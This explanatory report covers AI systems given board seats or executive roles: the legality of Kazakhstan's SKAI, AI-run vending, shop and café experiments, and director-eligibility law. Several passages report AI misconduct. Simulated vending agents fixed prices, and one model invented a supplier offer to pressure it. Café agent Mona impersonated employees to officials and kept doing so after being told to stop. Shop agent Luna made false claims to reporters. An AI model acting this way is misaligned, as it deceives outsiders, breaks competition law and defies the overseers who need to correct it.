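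The announcement of October 2025 presented SKAI as a full voting member and did not mention a pilot. The fund's railway company described SKAI's position more cautiously in 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. A section of its draft listing document, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a listing document, so lawyers tend to word it more carefully than a press office would.

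"Additional" may mean that the board has all the directors it needs without SKAI, but official counts include SKAI. After Dossayev left, the stock exchange KASE reported in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) that the board consisted of "seven people", though only six members were human. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) put the number at eight after the election of Nurlan Baibazarov, the president's new economic aide.

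### The legal dispute

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's Joint-Stock Companies Law provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Samruk-Kazyna is a joint-stock company, but it has its own law, which overrides the general law where the two conflict.

The fund relies on that second law. When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders wrote to ask about SKAI, the fund cited Article 8(1), under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. The article doesn't require these members to be human, so the fund reads it as allowing the government to elect any person or thing it chooses.

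This argument has some merit. Parliament wrote the law specifically for Samruk-Kazyna, and the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* makes the sole shareholder the fund's highest body. A legislature that wanted to let the government choose the board freely might well have used such broad wording.

But Article 8(1) settles who elects the directors, not who is eligible. Unicase Law Firm points out that under Article 2(3) of the same law, the Joint-Stock Companies Law still applies to the fund unless the fund's law provides otherwise. It isn't obvious that saying nothing about eligibility counts as providing otherwise. If it did, the government could also elect another company as a director. The Astana International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial law, allows companies to be directors, but Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not.

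The fund has also undercut its own argument by stating in its sustainability report that its criteria for choosing directors follow the Joint-Stock Companies Law, without mentioning an exception for SKAI. If that law governs the choice of directors, its most basic requirement presumably applies too.

Kazakhstan's financial regulator has concluded that the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. This weakens the fund's position a good deal, because the objection now comes from a public authority as well as private lawyers and shareholders' representatives. SKAI has kept its seat, and Birchall doesn't report any penalty or order to remove it. A court could still disagree with the regulator.

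The government probably could not solve the problem by issuing another decision. The fund's own law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2012) requires the government to act as sole shareholder by resolution, and a government resolution cannot ordinarily override a statute. Parliament could solve it by enacting a sentence that permits the fund to elect an AI system. The fund could ask for this change, as it was already seeking an amendment in 2025 to abolish a committee it no longer needed.

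### Ballots, quorum and delegation

Unicase asked whether SKAI's participation could put the board's decisions at risk, though it did not challenge the appointment itself. The question matters to anyone who does business with the fund. The board can set the terms of large bond issues, buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and take on debts equal to a tenth of the fund's equity. Kazakhstan's law on the fund also lets the board decide the price and number of shares that companies in the group sell to the public. If a court cancelled such a decision, it could affect investors who had already paid for the shares.

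Absentee voting causes the most obvious difficulty. SKAI cannot sign a ballot in the legal sense, so a person has to complete it, but Article 54(1) prohibits directors from delegating their functions to others. If SKAI is a director, its operator may be carrying out functions that SKAI is not allowed to delegate. If it is not a director, the ballot should not count.

The fund could reply that the operator only passes on SKAI's vote, just as a director with a broken arm may dictate a vote to a secretary without delegating the decision. The comparison would be fair if SKAI received the same papers as everyone else, answered a fixed question, and had its answer recorded word for word. It is much less convincing if the operator chooses the documents, rewrites the question after an unwelcome answer, or runs the model several times and picks one result. Even an honest operator has to decide whether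 a long, qualified recommendation amounts to a yes. Unicase treats delegation as a possible reading of these arrangements, and nobody outside the fund knows enough about them to be sure.

SKAI's ballot also raises a quorum problem. Under Article 58(4), an absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive by the deadline. Suppose the quorum is half of the members, and on a board of seven only SKAI and three humans reply. Four ballots are enough. If a court later ruled that SKAI had never been a member, the board would have had six members, and the three human ballots would still be enough. But if the court threw out SKAI's ballot and still counted seven seats, the decision would be invalid because it was one ballot short.

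A close vote would be more vulnerable. If a proposal passed by four votes to three with SKAI in favour, removing its vote would leave a tie, and the proposal would fail unless the chairman had a casting vote.

In 2025 these dangers were mostly theoretical. Five of the human directors took part in all 21 meetings, so the board would have met a quorum of half its members every time without SKAI. If the humans also agreed, SKAI's vote didn't affect the result. Anyone challenging a decision would then have to argue that an ineligible member's involvement invalidates it even when the result would have been the same. A court might reject that argument because the human votes were valid. It might be more receptive if SKAI's analysis had persuaded the humans, although the board could have lawfully obtained the same analysis by using SKAI as an adviser.

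### Who could go to court?

Very few people could bring such a case. Unicase explains that Article 58 allows a director to challenge a decision if the board did not follow the required procedure and the director voted against the decision or did not take part. A shareholder can also sue over a decision that breaks the law or the charter if it also harms the rights or legitimate interests of the company or the shareholder.

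Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. The minority shareholders' association could write to the fund, but its members own shares in other companies, including some that the fund controls, rather than in the fund itself. The fund's bondholders are creditors and aren't shareholders either.

This leaves the directors. Dossayev took part in none of the three meetings held in 2025 after he joined the board, so he might have met the condition about absence. But he was a senior official in the president's administration, and it seems very unlikely that he would have sued over a project the fund had presented to the president. Independent directors may be freer to object, but the government elects them and decides whether to renew their terms. SKAI was also absent from a meeting, but it has no legal capacity to sue.

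A challenge is therefore unlikely while the government supports the arrangement, but a later government might regret a sale or a loan and use SKAI's participation as a pretext to contest it. Unicase advises companies that make deals with the group to ask for a written promise of compensation, including lost profits, in case a court cancels a decision on procedural grounds. It also suggests that buyers of the group's securities ask the state and the fund to confirm that decisions involving SKAI are lawful. Unicase is a law firm and benefits if clients worry about such problems, but the fund would risk little by making a written promise if it is confident in its position.

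The fund could remove most of the risk more easily by recording two results for each decision, one with SKAI's vote and one without. As long as the humans alone formed a quorum and a majority, an opponent would have few grounds to challenge the decision. The records would also show the public whether SKAI's vote had ever changed a result. But this would come close to treating SKAI as an adviser.

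### The detentions and the new leadership

The fund reported good results for most of 2026. Zhakupov told the board that revenue from January to July was 12.5 trillion tenge, 5% above plan, and that profit was also ahead of target, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting*.

In November the authorities detained the heads of Samruk-Kazyna and its railway company, KTZ, along with senior managers of the uranium producer Kazatomprom, according to Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* ("Why the management of the Samruk-Kazyna fund needs to change", 2026). The detentions do not establish that anyone committed a crime. Kazatomprom's shares came under pressure after the news. Some analysts told Forbes.kz that the damage was mainly to the companies' reputations, while others saw deeper problems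 in how the fund is governed and how much it interferes in its subsidiaries. The timing of KTZ's public share sale was also in doubt, according to the article.

No evidence connects SKAI to the detentions. Nobody has published what information SKAI had, whether anyone asked it about the matters under investigation, or what it answered. Without those details, the outcome of the investigation can't show whether SKAI did its job well or badly.

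On 1 December 2026 the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, as the fund's chief executive. Tokayev held a meeting about the fund the same day, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). He said the fund had grown to $96 billion in assets but that people had come to associate it with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption. He criticised "ineffective boards of directors" in particular, and gave the government a month to prepare reforms.

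Tokayev also criticized the fund's procurement, which SKAI had reported on at its first meeting. He said that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchases were between companies in its own group, and that the fund had a conflict of interest because it wrote the rules, made the purchases and checked its own compliance. The figures attributed to SKAI in October 2025 measured how much the fund bought from domestic producers, not how it chose them, so SKAI's report and Tokayev's criticism could both be accurate.

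The reforms may well change the board's membership, but at the same meeting Tokayev urged the fund and its companies to lead in adopting AI, and said that Kazakhstan should develop its own. SKAI was still a member of the board, as a pilot, when Birchall wrote about it on 10 November, shortly before the change of leadership.

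## Has an AI ever done a chief executive's job?

The closest known cases are small businesses that AI agents have run, mostly at a loss. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as email and a bank card so that it can work through a long task in many steps. Since 2025, agents have chosen the stock and set the prices for vending machines, a shop and a café, and have also hired people at the shop and the café. The best-known systems with the title of chief executive, Tang Yu and Mika, had less to do.

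### Tang Yu and Mika

According to Meta-Guide, NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese developer of online games, announced on 25 August 2022 that a program called Tang Yu was now the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. The title normally means that several people take turns in the post. NetDragon expected the program to speed up routine processes, supply data for everyday decisions and help manage risk.

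Most chief executives have staff who do this sort of work for them. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm*, described Tang Yu discussing problems with employees in the United States and Russia on the same Monday morning. Software can easily hold several conversations at once, but a chief executive also has to settle the problems. It is unclear whether Tang Yu could spend money, hire anyone or overrule a manager.

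Tang Yu's title was also at a subsidiary, so the human board and executives of the listed parent company outranked whoever held it. NetDragon (2024) still called Tang Yu its rotating chief executive when an industry forum named the program "China's Best Virtual Employee of the Year". The award was for technical innovation and potential uses, so it is not evidence that the subsidiary was well run.

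NetDragon's shares rose in the months after the appointment, and some commentators credited Tang Yu. But these were shares in the parent group, which earned about half of its 7 billion yuan of revenue in 2021 from games and the rest from other businesses. Their price also depended on the wider stock market and on investors' views of Chinese technology companies. The announcement itself may have attracted some buyers, regardless of what the program did.

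In 2022, the rum producer Dictador announced that its chief executive would be Mika, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics. Foodservice and Hospitality reported that Mika would be the company's "official face" and a board member responsible for the Arthouse Spirits DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members hold assets together and usually vote on them through software. This one had a collection of old and rare rums reportedly worth over $50 million, but Mika's duties there seem to have been mostly communicating with the members.

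Mika's tasks included identifying potential clients and selecting artists to design bottles, according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company*, which called the robot an "experimental CEO". Human executives made the major decisions, and Mika could not fire anyone, according to The Teenager Today's *Meet Mika*. Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* described the robot as a research project of the two companies.

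The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay called the appointment a "wonderful little PR stunt" in *The skeuomorphic fallacy* (2023). Dictador's own description partly supports this, since being the official face of a company is a public relations job.

### Tests with a simulated company and a simulated board

In 2024, researchers at Cambridge tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, could run a company in a computer game. Between February and July, 344 people played the game, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. They were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each player made a chief executive's decisions in a simplified model of the American car industry, which used real data on sales, past prices and the effects of Covid-19, according to The Lowdown Blog (2024). A virtual board could dismiss players who did badly.

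GPT-4o did better than the humans on the main business figures until a market shock hit. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, it was poorly prepared because it had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could after its early successes. The best students had grown more carefully and kept room to adapt. The bank executives made the same mistake as the model, and the virtual board dismissed them sooner than the students.

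The researchers concluded that AI lacks the human intuition and foresight needed for big disruptions. That conclusion seems too strong, because the executives were human and presumably had plenty of intuition. The comparison also involved only four of the 344 people (the two best students and two executives), so luck could explain much of the difference. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, founded the company that designed the game.

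In the game, GPT-4o's choices took effect without anyone's approval. But the designers had set the options and supplied the figures needed to choose between them. A real chief executive has to discover problems, often from people who would rather hide them, and then persuade others to carry out the solutions. The model is also more than two years old, so its result has little bearing on what AI can do now.

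In 2025 researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton studied boards rather than chief executives. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* compares human boards with a simulated board of several AI agents, which exchanged messages to discuss the same business case. The AI board did better at both discussion and decision-making, according to Director, the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors.

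A written case suits a language model very well because someone has already collected the relevant facts in text. The model can read it in seconds, while a busy director may only skim it. Nobody carried out either board's decisions, so there were no profits or losses to compare and nothing for a human to overrule. A board can discuss a case thoroughly and still choose badly. The lead researchers, Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich, recommended that human boards work with AI, for example to narrow the gap between what managers know and what directors know.

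### Claudius and its chief executive

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a very small but real business, a shop in its San Francisco office made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and also acted as its wholesaler, without telling the model.

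Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

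For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had software to track customers and orders. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare as the phase went on, while the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash wrote that "all financial decisions require CEO approval" and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Cash also reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small.

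After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the business more than a discount would have. Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, and refused more than a hundred. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

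Although Cash had the right to refuse every one of these requests, its authority was mostly nominal. Aghion and Tirole would expect this from a superior who knows no more than the subordinate. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions.

A simpler change apparently helped the vending business more than a chief executive did. Anthropic made Claudius check the price and delivery time of each new product before making an offer. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but also to promises Claudius could keep.

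Humans kept several important powers. Claudius could not pay for purchases itself, so a person checked each one. Staff also stepped in when the agents were about to break the law. Both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard, though it had no authority to employ people, and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.

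An employee called Mihir took the chief executive's job for a while. Anthropic had asked staff to vote on a name for the new agent, and Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself was the elected chief executive. The organisers, who had kept the power to appoint and remove the chief executive, had to restore Cash.

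The *Wall Street Journal* later tested the agents in its newsroom, where the customers tried hard to cheat them. According to the newspaper's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 bought for "marketing purposes", and the journalists staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt. Few real shops have customers who try this hard to mislead the manager, but chief executives do negotiate with suppliers and rivals who have strong reasons to mislead them.

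### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs had built a simulated vending business before it helped Anthropic with the real one. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model $500 and a year of simulated time. The model orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late or never. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs.

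A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to stay consistent for far longer than in an ordinary conversation. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. That is about 22 times its starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, almost six times as much as Claude Opus 5.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could achieve, not an average of human players' results. An ordinary shopkeeper might do much worse. The simulation also leaves out employees, landlords and officials, and its customers respond as programmed. But no human checks the model's decisions during the year, so the simulation tests what a model can do alone more directly than Project Vend did.

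In a second version, called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the round of 24 July with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with about $3,200. The three knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's balance as $11,182, which appears to be its result from the solo test.

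The models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. American companies and managers that fix prices with a competitor can face criminal charges.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model invented a cheaper offer to pressure a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

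These faults are almost the opposite of Claudius's. Anthropic thought Claudius made poor decisions because its training had made it too eager to help customers, whereas the 2026 models cheated and colluded to make money. A test that counts only the final balance rewards such behaviour if it works. A company's directors would also have to care about how the money was made, because the company could be fined.

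### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Bloomberg wrote in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) that Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer". Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

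Luna decided nearly everything else. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. Luna had much more freedom over a chief executive's everyday decisions than Claudius, which needed a human to buy a box of crisps.

Luna's statements about the shop are not always reliable. When Sherwood News asked how the business earned money, Luna listed tea first among the things it sold. It had also told an NBC News reporter about the tea, but the shop had none, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease. A chief executive who gave such answers to a bank or an investor could get the company into trouble.

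By August the shop had made sales but no profit. A visitor in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The rent is $7,500 a month. If the shop keeps half of each item's price after paying the supplier, it has to sell $15,000 worth of goods a month to cover the rent, before paying any wages. Many human shopkeepers would fail at this too, and new shops often lose money at first. Andon Labs could have learned more by giving a person the same budget to run a second shop.

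Andon Labs can also benefit from a shop that loses money, because the shop brings publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing, and admitted that reporting on it helped the company.

The company's café in Stockholm opened in the same month. Its manager, an agent called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, while Mona handles almost everything else, including hiring and stock, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. In its first weeks the café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink. By then it had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-time opening costs.

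Customers seem to have lost interest since. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings. But the lack of customers is a much bigger problem than the fees. If each customer spends $6, nine customers bring in $54, which would not pay a barista for a day even if the model were free.

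Some of Mona's mistakes came from not understanding the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. These errors were cheap, and the people there noticed them at once. In a large company, a wrong order can be much harder to spot and cost much more.

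More worryingly, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing authority under an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The right to overrule an agent is of limited use if the agent doesn't then follow the instruction. The company could have prevented a repeat by having a person approve every email to the authorities, but Mona would then have had less freedom to run the café.

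### Who is in charge at Andon Market?

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that the company's agents were running real businesses without any human decision-makers. He said of the vending machines, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may have meant the machines in offices, where profits had improved. Andon Labs' own estimate for the simulated version suggests that humans could do much better.

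People were involved in the shop's first dismissal of an employee, in August, which does not fit the claim that no human makes decisions. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing about the employee's contract until Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Stan reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

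Luna's recommendation probably mattered, since Andon Labs might have kept the employee if Luna had advised it to. But the company decided when to raise the question and how to word it, and those two decisions make up much of a chair's power over a board's agenda. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. If the company hadn't asked, Luna might have continued giving warnings for months.

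Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone at the shop, and it guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. As a result, Luna can choose staff and advise on dismissing them, but does not have the final say on either.

In its interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title of "de facto CEO", said that it owned the shop, and called the people at Andon Labs a "board of advisers". In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, it wrote that Andon Labs had given it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". But Andon Labs supplied the money, holds the lease, employs the staff, and can change Luna's instructions or switch it off.

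A human chief executive can also be overruled or fired, so the company's control over Luna does not by itself disqualify it. But most boards expect the chief executive to notice problems and report them, and at Andon Market it was the owner who noticed the lateness and raised it with the manager. An agent that makes dozens of reasonable decisions a day but forgets its own rules still needs somebody to watch it, and that person is doing part of the chief executive's job.

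Nobody has tested AI in this way on other parts of the job at a large company. Luna manages a few people directly, whereas the head of a large company works mainly through other managers, who have their own ambitions and may not report everything they know. Seymour Cash's subordinate was another copy of the same model. None of these agents has had to raise money from sceptical investors, close a factory or decide whether to buy a rival.

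The shop's results may also understate what the best models of 2026 can do. In August Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might well remember its attendance policy, but it would still have to sell candles in a shop with few customers. The simulations also suggest that the owner would need to check how the model treated competitors.

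In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. Outside owners will have less reason than Andon Labs to keep an unprofitable AI manager for publicity. If many of them pay for an agent and keep it after seeing a year of accounts, that will be better evidence of its ability than anything from Andon Labs' own shops.

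## Must a director be a human being?

Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, which excludes an AI agent however well it could run the business. Britain requires only one human on each board and lets companies take the other seats. France lets a company be a director if it appoints a human to represent it. Neither country lets software be a director, because a program isn't a legal person.

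### Who may sit on a board

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company may add its own qualifications, such as owning shares, but it cannot waive this one. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that most other American states have followed at least in part, has the same effect. Its section 8.03 requires directors to be "individuals", whereas the act uses "person" to include companies.

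Germany's rule is stricter. Section 76(3) of its Stock Corporation Act requires every member of the management board to be a natural person with full legal capacity, which excludes children, and bars people recently convicted of certain financial crimes. Members of the supervisory board, which appoints the management board, must also be human.

Until 2008, a British company could have a board made up entirely of other companies. Section 155 of the Companies Act then required at least one director to be a natural person, and companies with only corporate directors had until October 2010 to appoint one, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Companies Act 2006* (2010). According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, any legal person may fill the remaining seats, so a board of one human and six companies would be lawful.

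In 2015 Parliament voted to allow only natural persons as directors, subject to exceptions that the government could make by regulation. Company Law Club's *Abolition of corporate directors* gave April 2016 as the expected date, with 12 months for existing corporate directors to leave. The law firm Browne Jacobson later wrote that the ban had been delayed several times and had no confirmed date. The government has still not brought it into force, so section 155 still applies. The ban was meant to make it harder for people to hide behind companies they had placed on other companies' boards, and had nothing to do with AI.

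Hong Kong adopted a rule like Britain's ten weeks before Deep Knowledge Ventures announced VITAL's appointment. Since 3 March 2014, section 457 of its Companies Ordinance has required private companies to have at least one human director. Public companies, and private companies in the same group as a listed company, may not have corporate directors. If Deep Knowledge Ventures was an ordinary private company, its human directors satisfied the rule, and another company could have taken the sixth seat. VITAL could not legally take it because it was neither a human nor a company.

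France's Commercial Code allows a company to be a director of a *société anonyme*, the usual form for large French businesses. The corporate director must name a permanent representative, who has the same duties and the same civil and criminal liability as an individual director. The corporate director is also liable, and if it dismisses the representative, it must name a replacement at once. A human therefore still attends the meetings, casts the vote and can be held liable for it.

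| Law | Who may be a director | Can a company be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 141(b) | Natural persons only | No |
| Model Business Corporation Act, section 8.03 | Individuals only | No |
| Germany, section 76(3) | Natural persons with full legal capacity | No |
| United Kingdom, section 155 | Any legal person, if at least one director is human | Yes |
| Hong Kong, section 457 | The same, for most private companies | Yes |
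| France, article L225-20 | Any legal person, but a company needs a human representative | Yes |

### Why software fails every version of the rule

Human beings are legal persons from birth, and companies become legal persons when they register under a statute that gives them that status. A program cannot gain personhood in either way, and the law treats it as something people own or license. Even section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a flexible statute, lets a company's charter transfer the board's powers only to a "person or persons". That term may include another company, but it does not naturally include software.

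Registering a program would also be harder than registering a company. A company keeps its identity even when all its shareholders and staff change, because the register tracks it by name and number. Nobody has settled what would make a program the same director from one meeting to the next. International Holding Company changed the supplier of its AI observer and kept the observer's name. An operator could run two copies of the same model, give them different board papers and get opposite votes. A law that admitted AI directors would have to specify whether the company had elected the model, its instructions or only the name.

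A legislature could create a new kind of legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", partly so that they could pay for damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had turned against giving AI legal personality.

A legislature could also count a program's output as a vote without making the program a legal person. Samruk-Kazyna's argument for SKAI comes close to this, since the fund claims that its own law already lets the government elect anything it likes. But nobody would owe any duties for such a vote unless the statute assigned them to someone.

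### Does the rule cover chief executives?

A chief executive who also sits on the board must meet the requirements for directors. Whether a chief executive who doesn't sit on the board must be a human being varies by country.

Section 142 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's bylaws or board decide which officers it has, what their titles are and what they do, and doesn't require officers to be human. Its wording does imply that an officer is a "person", and it requires the company to have officers who can sign documents and one who records the meetings. A Delaware company could probably call a program its chief executive as long as humans held the offices the law requires. But the program couldn't sign an employment contract or owe the company anything, so the title would have little legal meaning. The Model Business Corporation Act suggests more strongly that officers must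 be human, because it allows "the same individual" to hold several offices.

At companies listed on American stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the principal executive officer to certify the financial reports and makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. If the chief executive were a program, a human would still have to certify the reports, and regulators would probably regard that human as the real chief executive.

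Britain does not require companies to have a chief executive. The head of a German stock corporation is a member of its management board and so must be a natural person under section 76(3). The French code also requires the general manager of a *société anonyme* to be a natural person.

When Tang Yu was appointed, Chinese law barred people without full legal capacity from being directors or senior managers. Its drafters evidently had humans in mind, and NetDragon could have argued that a "rotating chief executive" was not a manager in the law's sense. Companies that want the publicity of an AI leader can therefore give it an executive title more easily than a board seat, which may be one reason Tang Yu and Mika were given executive titles.

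### Duties and loyalty

Most legislatures wrote these rules with companies or unsuitable people in mind, so the usual reasons for them fit software unevenly.

One reason to require human directors is that directors owe the company care and loyalty. British law requires each director to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success. In a dispute, a court has to work out what the director believed. If the director is a program, the court can read its recommendation, but it is unclear whether the program believed anything, and the stated explanation may not be what produced the recommendation. People also give flattering accounts of their motives, but courts can cross-examine them and punish them for lying.

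Supporters of AI on boards reply that software has no career to protect and no friends among the managers. *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* (Akshaya Kamalnath, 2019) argues that AI could ease some familiar weaknesses of independent directors, who have little time, rely on management for information and tend to go along with the group. But Kamalnath sees AI as an aid to human directors, a role that doesn't require a board seat. SKAI's case also suggests that a program is no more independent than the people who operate it.

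*Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms* (Gramitto Ricci, 2020) looks to ancient Rome for a precedent. Roman businessmen often ran joint businesses through enslaved people they owned together, who lacked full legal capacity. Roman law made this workable by letting creditors sue the owners, in many cases up to the value of the assets the owners had set aside for the business. A legal system can therefore let someone without legal personality run a business, provided somebody else pays the debts.

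The analogy works better for a manager than for a director, though, because the enslaved manager carried out the owners' wishes. A director should be able to refuse a large shareholder's request that would harm the company, which is difficult for a program whose owner can rewrite its instructions.

### Liability

Directors who breach their duties may have to compensate the company. Fear of this should make human directors careful, but a program has no savings to lose.

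Human directors have less to fear from personal liability than this suggests. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Insurers and the companies usually pay. If directors so rarely pay, a board would seem to lose little by admitting an AI system that cannot.

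But a small number of payments could also mean that the threat of a lawsuit works. Directors who fear being sued hire advisers, ask questions and keep records, and then seldom lose a case. They also risk their reputations and, in serious cases, prison.

Martin Petrin (2019) expects AI to take over most of the work of managers and eventually of directors. In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI*, Petrin suggests that a single system could replace a board's human members, and the distinction between board and management could then disappear. Responsibility would shift towards the company and the businesses that supply the AI.

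This could work when the victim is an outsider, such as a customer. It works less well when the board has harmed the company itself, for example by overpaying for a rival. The company then holds the claim, and making it liable would only have it pay itself. Its shareholders would need a claim against the supplier, who would either refuse the risk or charge a lot for it.

In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller discuss companies run entirely by software. They think the first ones will probably be subsidiaries with narrow tasks. Penalties meant to deter managers would have little effect on such a company, so Armour and Eidenmüller want the law to focus more on the goals people give the software at the outset. In the vending simulations, models fixed prices and deceived suppliers when they had to maximise a bank balance, which supports this argument.

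This approach also makes it less important whether the software is a director. If the software's goals determine how the company behaves, the people who set those goals have much of the effective authority, and the law could impose duties on them directly.

### Disqualification and signatures

British courts can ban a person from being a director for up to 15 years. This protects other companies because a person cannot easily take on a new identity. A court could ban a program too, but its operator could change its name or a few lines of its instructions and offer it to another board, so it would make more sense to ban the operator. The people behind a banned company can similarly register a new one, which is one argument against letting companies serve as directors.

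Software does have one advantage here. If thousands of boards used the same faulty model, a regulator could remove it from all of them with a single order. A ban on a human director could not reach that many boards, but a faulty model shared so widely could also do more damage than most human directors could.

The need for signatures is the weakest reason for requiring a human director. Directors sign ballots, accounts and contracts, and a program cannot sign in the traditional sense. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, already recognises contracts between electronic agents even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. The company is bound because it chose to use the software. Legislatures could devise a similar rule for ballots if they had a good reason to let software vote.

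### Would reform be worth it?

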